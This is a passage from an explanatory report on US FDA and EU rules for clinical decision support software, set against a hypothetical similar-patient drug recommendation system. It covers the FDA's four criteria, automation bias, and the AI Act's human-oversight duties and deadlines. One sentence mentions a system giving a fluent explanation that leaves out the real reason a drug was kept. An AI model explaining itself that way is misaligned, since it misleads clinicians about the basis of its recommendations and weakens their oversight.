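In *An informatics consult approach for generating clinical evidence for treatment decisions*, another group of researchers tested a similar idea with one clinical example. Most of the clinicians surveyed thought they should have access to such a service. According to the study, researchers still have to evaluate how the service affects real decisions.

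### American rules: can the doctor review the basis?

In the United States, software that supports treatment decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria in a 2016 law. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance document from January 2026, explains how the Food and Drug Administration interprets them. The guidance is not binding. In simplified form, the software must:

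1. not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing;
2. work with medical information about the patient, or with other medical information such as guidelines;
3. support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it;
4. let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it.

A system that reads notes and diagnosis codes would meet the first criterion. It also looks able to meet the third, because the FDA accepts a list of treatment options. The agency even intends not to enforce device rules against software that recommends one antibiotic, if that is the only clinically appropriate option and the software meets the other criteria.

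The fourth criterion is harder, as two of the FDA's examples show. In both, software ranks approved drugs for a patient using outcomes from a database of clinical studies. The version for cancer is not a device because it gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows warnings and contraindications. The version for depression is a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies.

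By analogy, a similar-patient system would have to show the cases it retrieved and how they match the patient. That may not be enough, because the FDA also recommends telling doctors which data the software relies on, how well it did in validation studies, and whether any expected information is missing. Mrs. Dunn's doctor, for example, would need to know that the system had never received her eGFR. A fluent explanation written after the drug list is final would not meet the rule's purpose if it left out the real reason for keeping a drug, but PACE-RAG's revision log would come closer to meeting it.

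Past prescriptions may also be the wrong kind of source. The FDA repeatedly refers to "well-understood and accepted sources", by which it generally means sources such as peer-reviewed research, clinical guidelines and consensus documents. A hospital's unreviewed drug orders do not clearly belong in that group. The FDA does allow software for lung disease to compare a patient's daily steps with those of similar people in the software's database. But that comparison only gives context for follow-up options, and it leaves open whether software may propose a drug because similar patients received it.

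The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It links this to automation bias, which it says increases in urgent situations and can lead to both wrong actions and omissions. It cites only a 2004 conference paper for this, although stronger evidence on automation bias now exists.

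The FDA still has not explained which decisions are "time critical", according to the law firm Covington's analysis, *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). The guidance does list software that offers guideline-based treatment options for adults with pneumonia symptoms as an example of a non-device. If Mrs. Dunn went into septic shock, the same software might count as a device because the decision would be more urgent.

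If a system met all four criteria, the FDA would not regulate it as a device. That would not show that the system is safe, so the hospital would have to judge the evidence itself. The FDA may yet say more about language models. In an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, it invited comments until October 19 on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterward. The paper does not change any rules.

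### European rules

European law has no direct equivalent of the American exemption for software that lets doctors review the basis for its recommendations. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for treatment decisions generally belongs to a class of devices that an independent body must assess before sale. A commercial system that suggested drugs for Mrs. Dunn would probably need this assessment even if it showed her doctor every similar patient.

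The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in products that need such an assessment. One duty is human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name, and to disregard or override the output.

Most of these duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in 2026. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect on August 2, 2026.

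The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), describes the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, is more critical, arguing that the EU has mainly given itself more time without fixing excessive demands on high-risk systems. Until the new dates arrive, the Medical Device Regulation remains the main safeguard for prescribing software in Europe.
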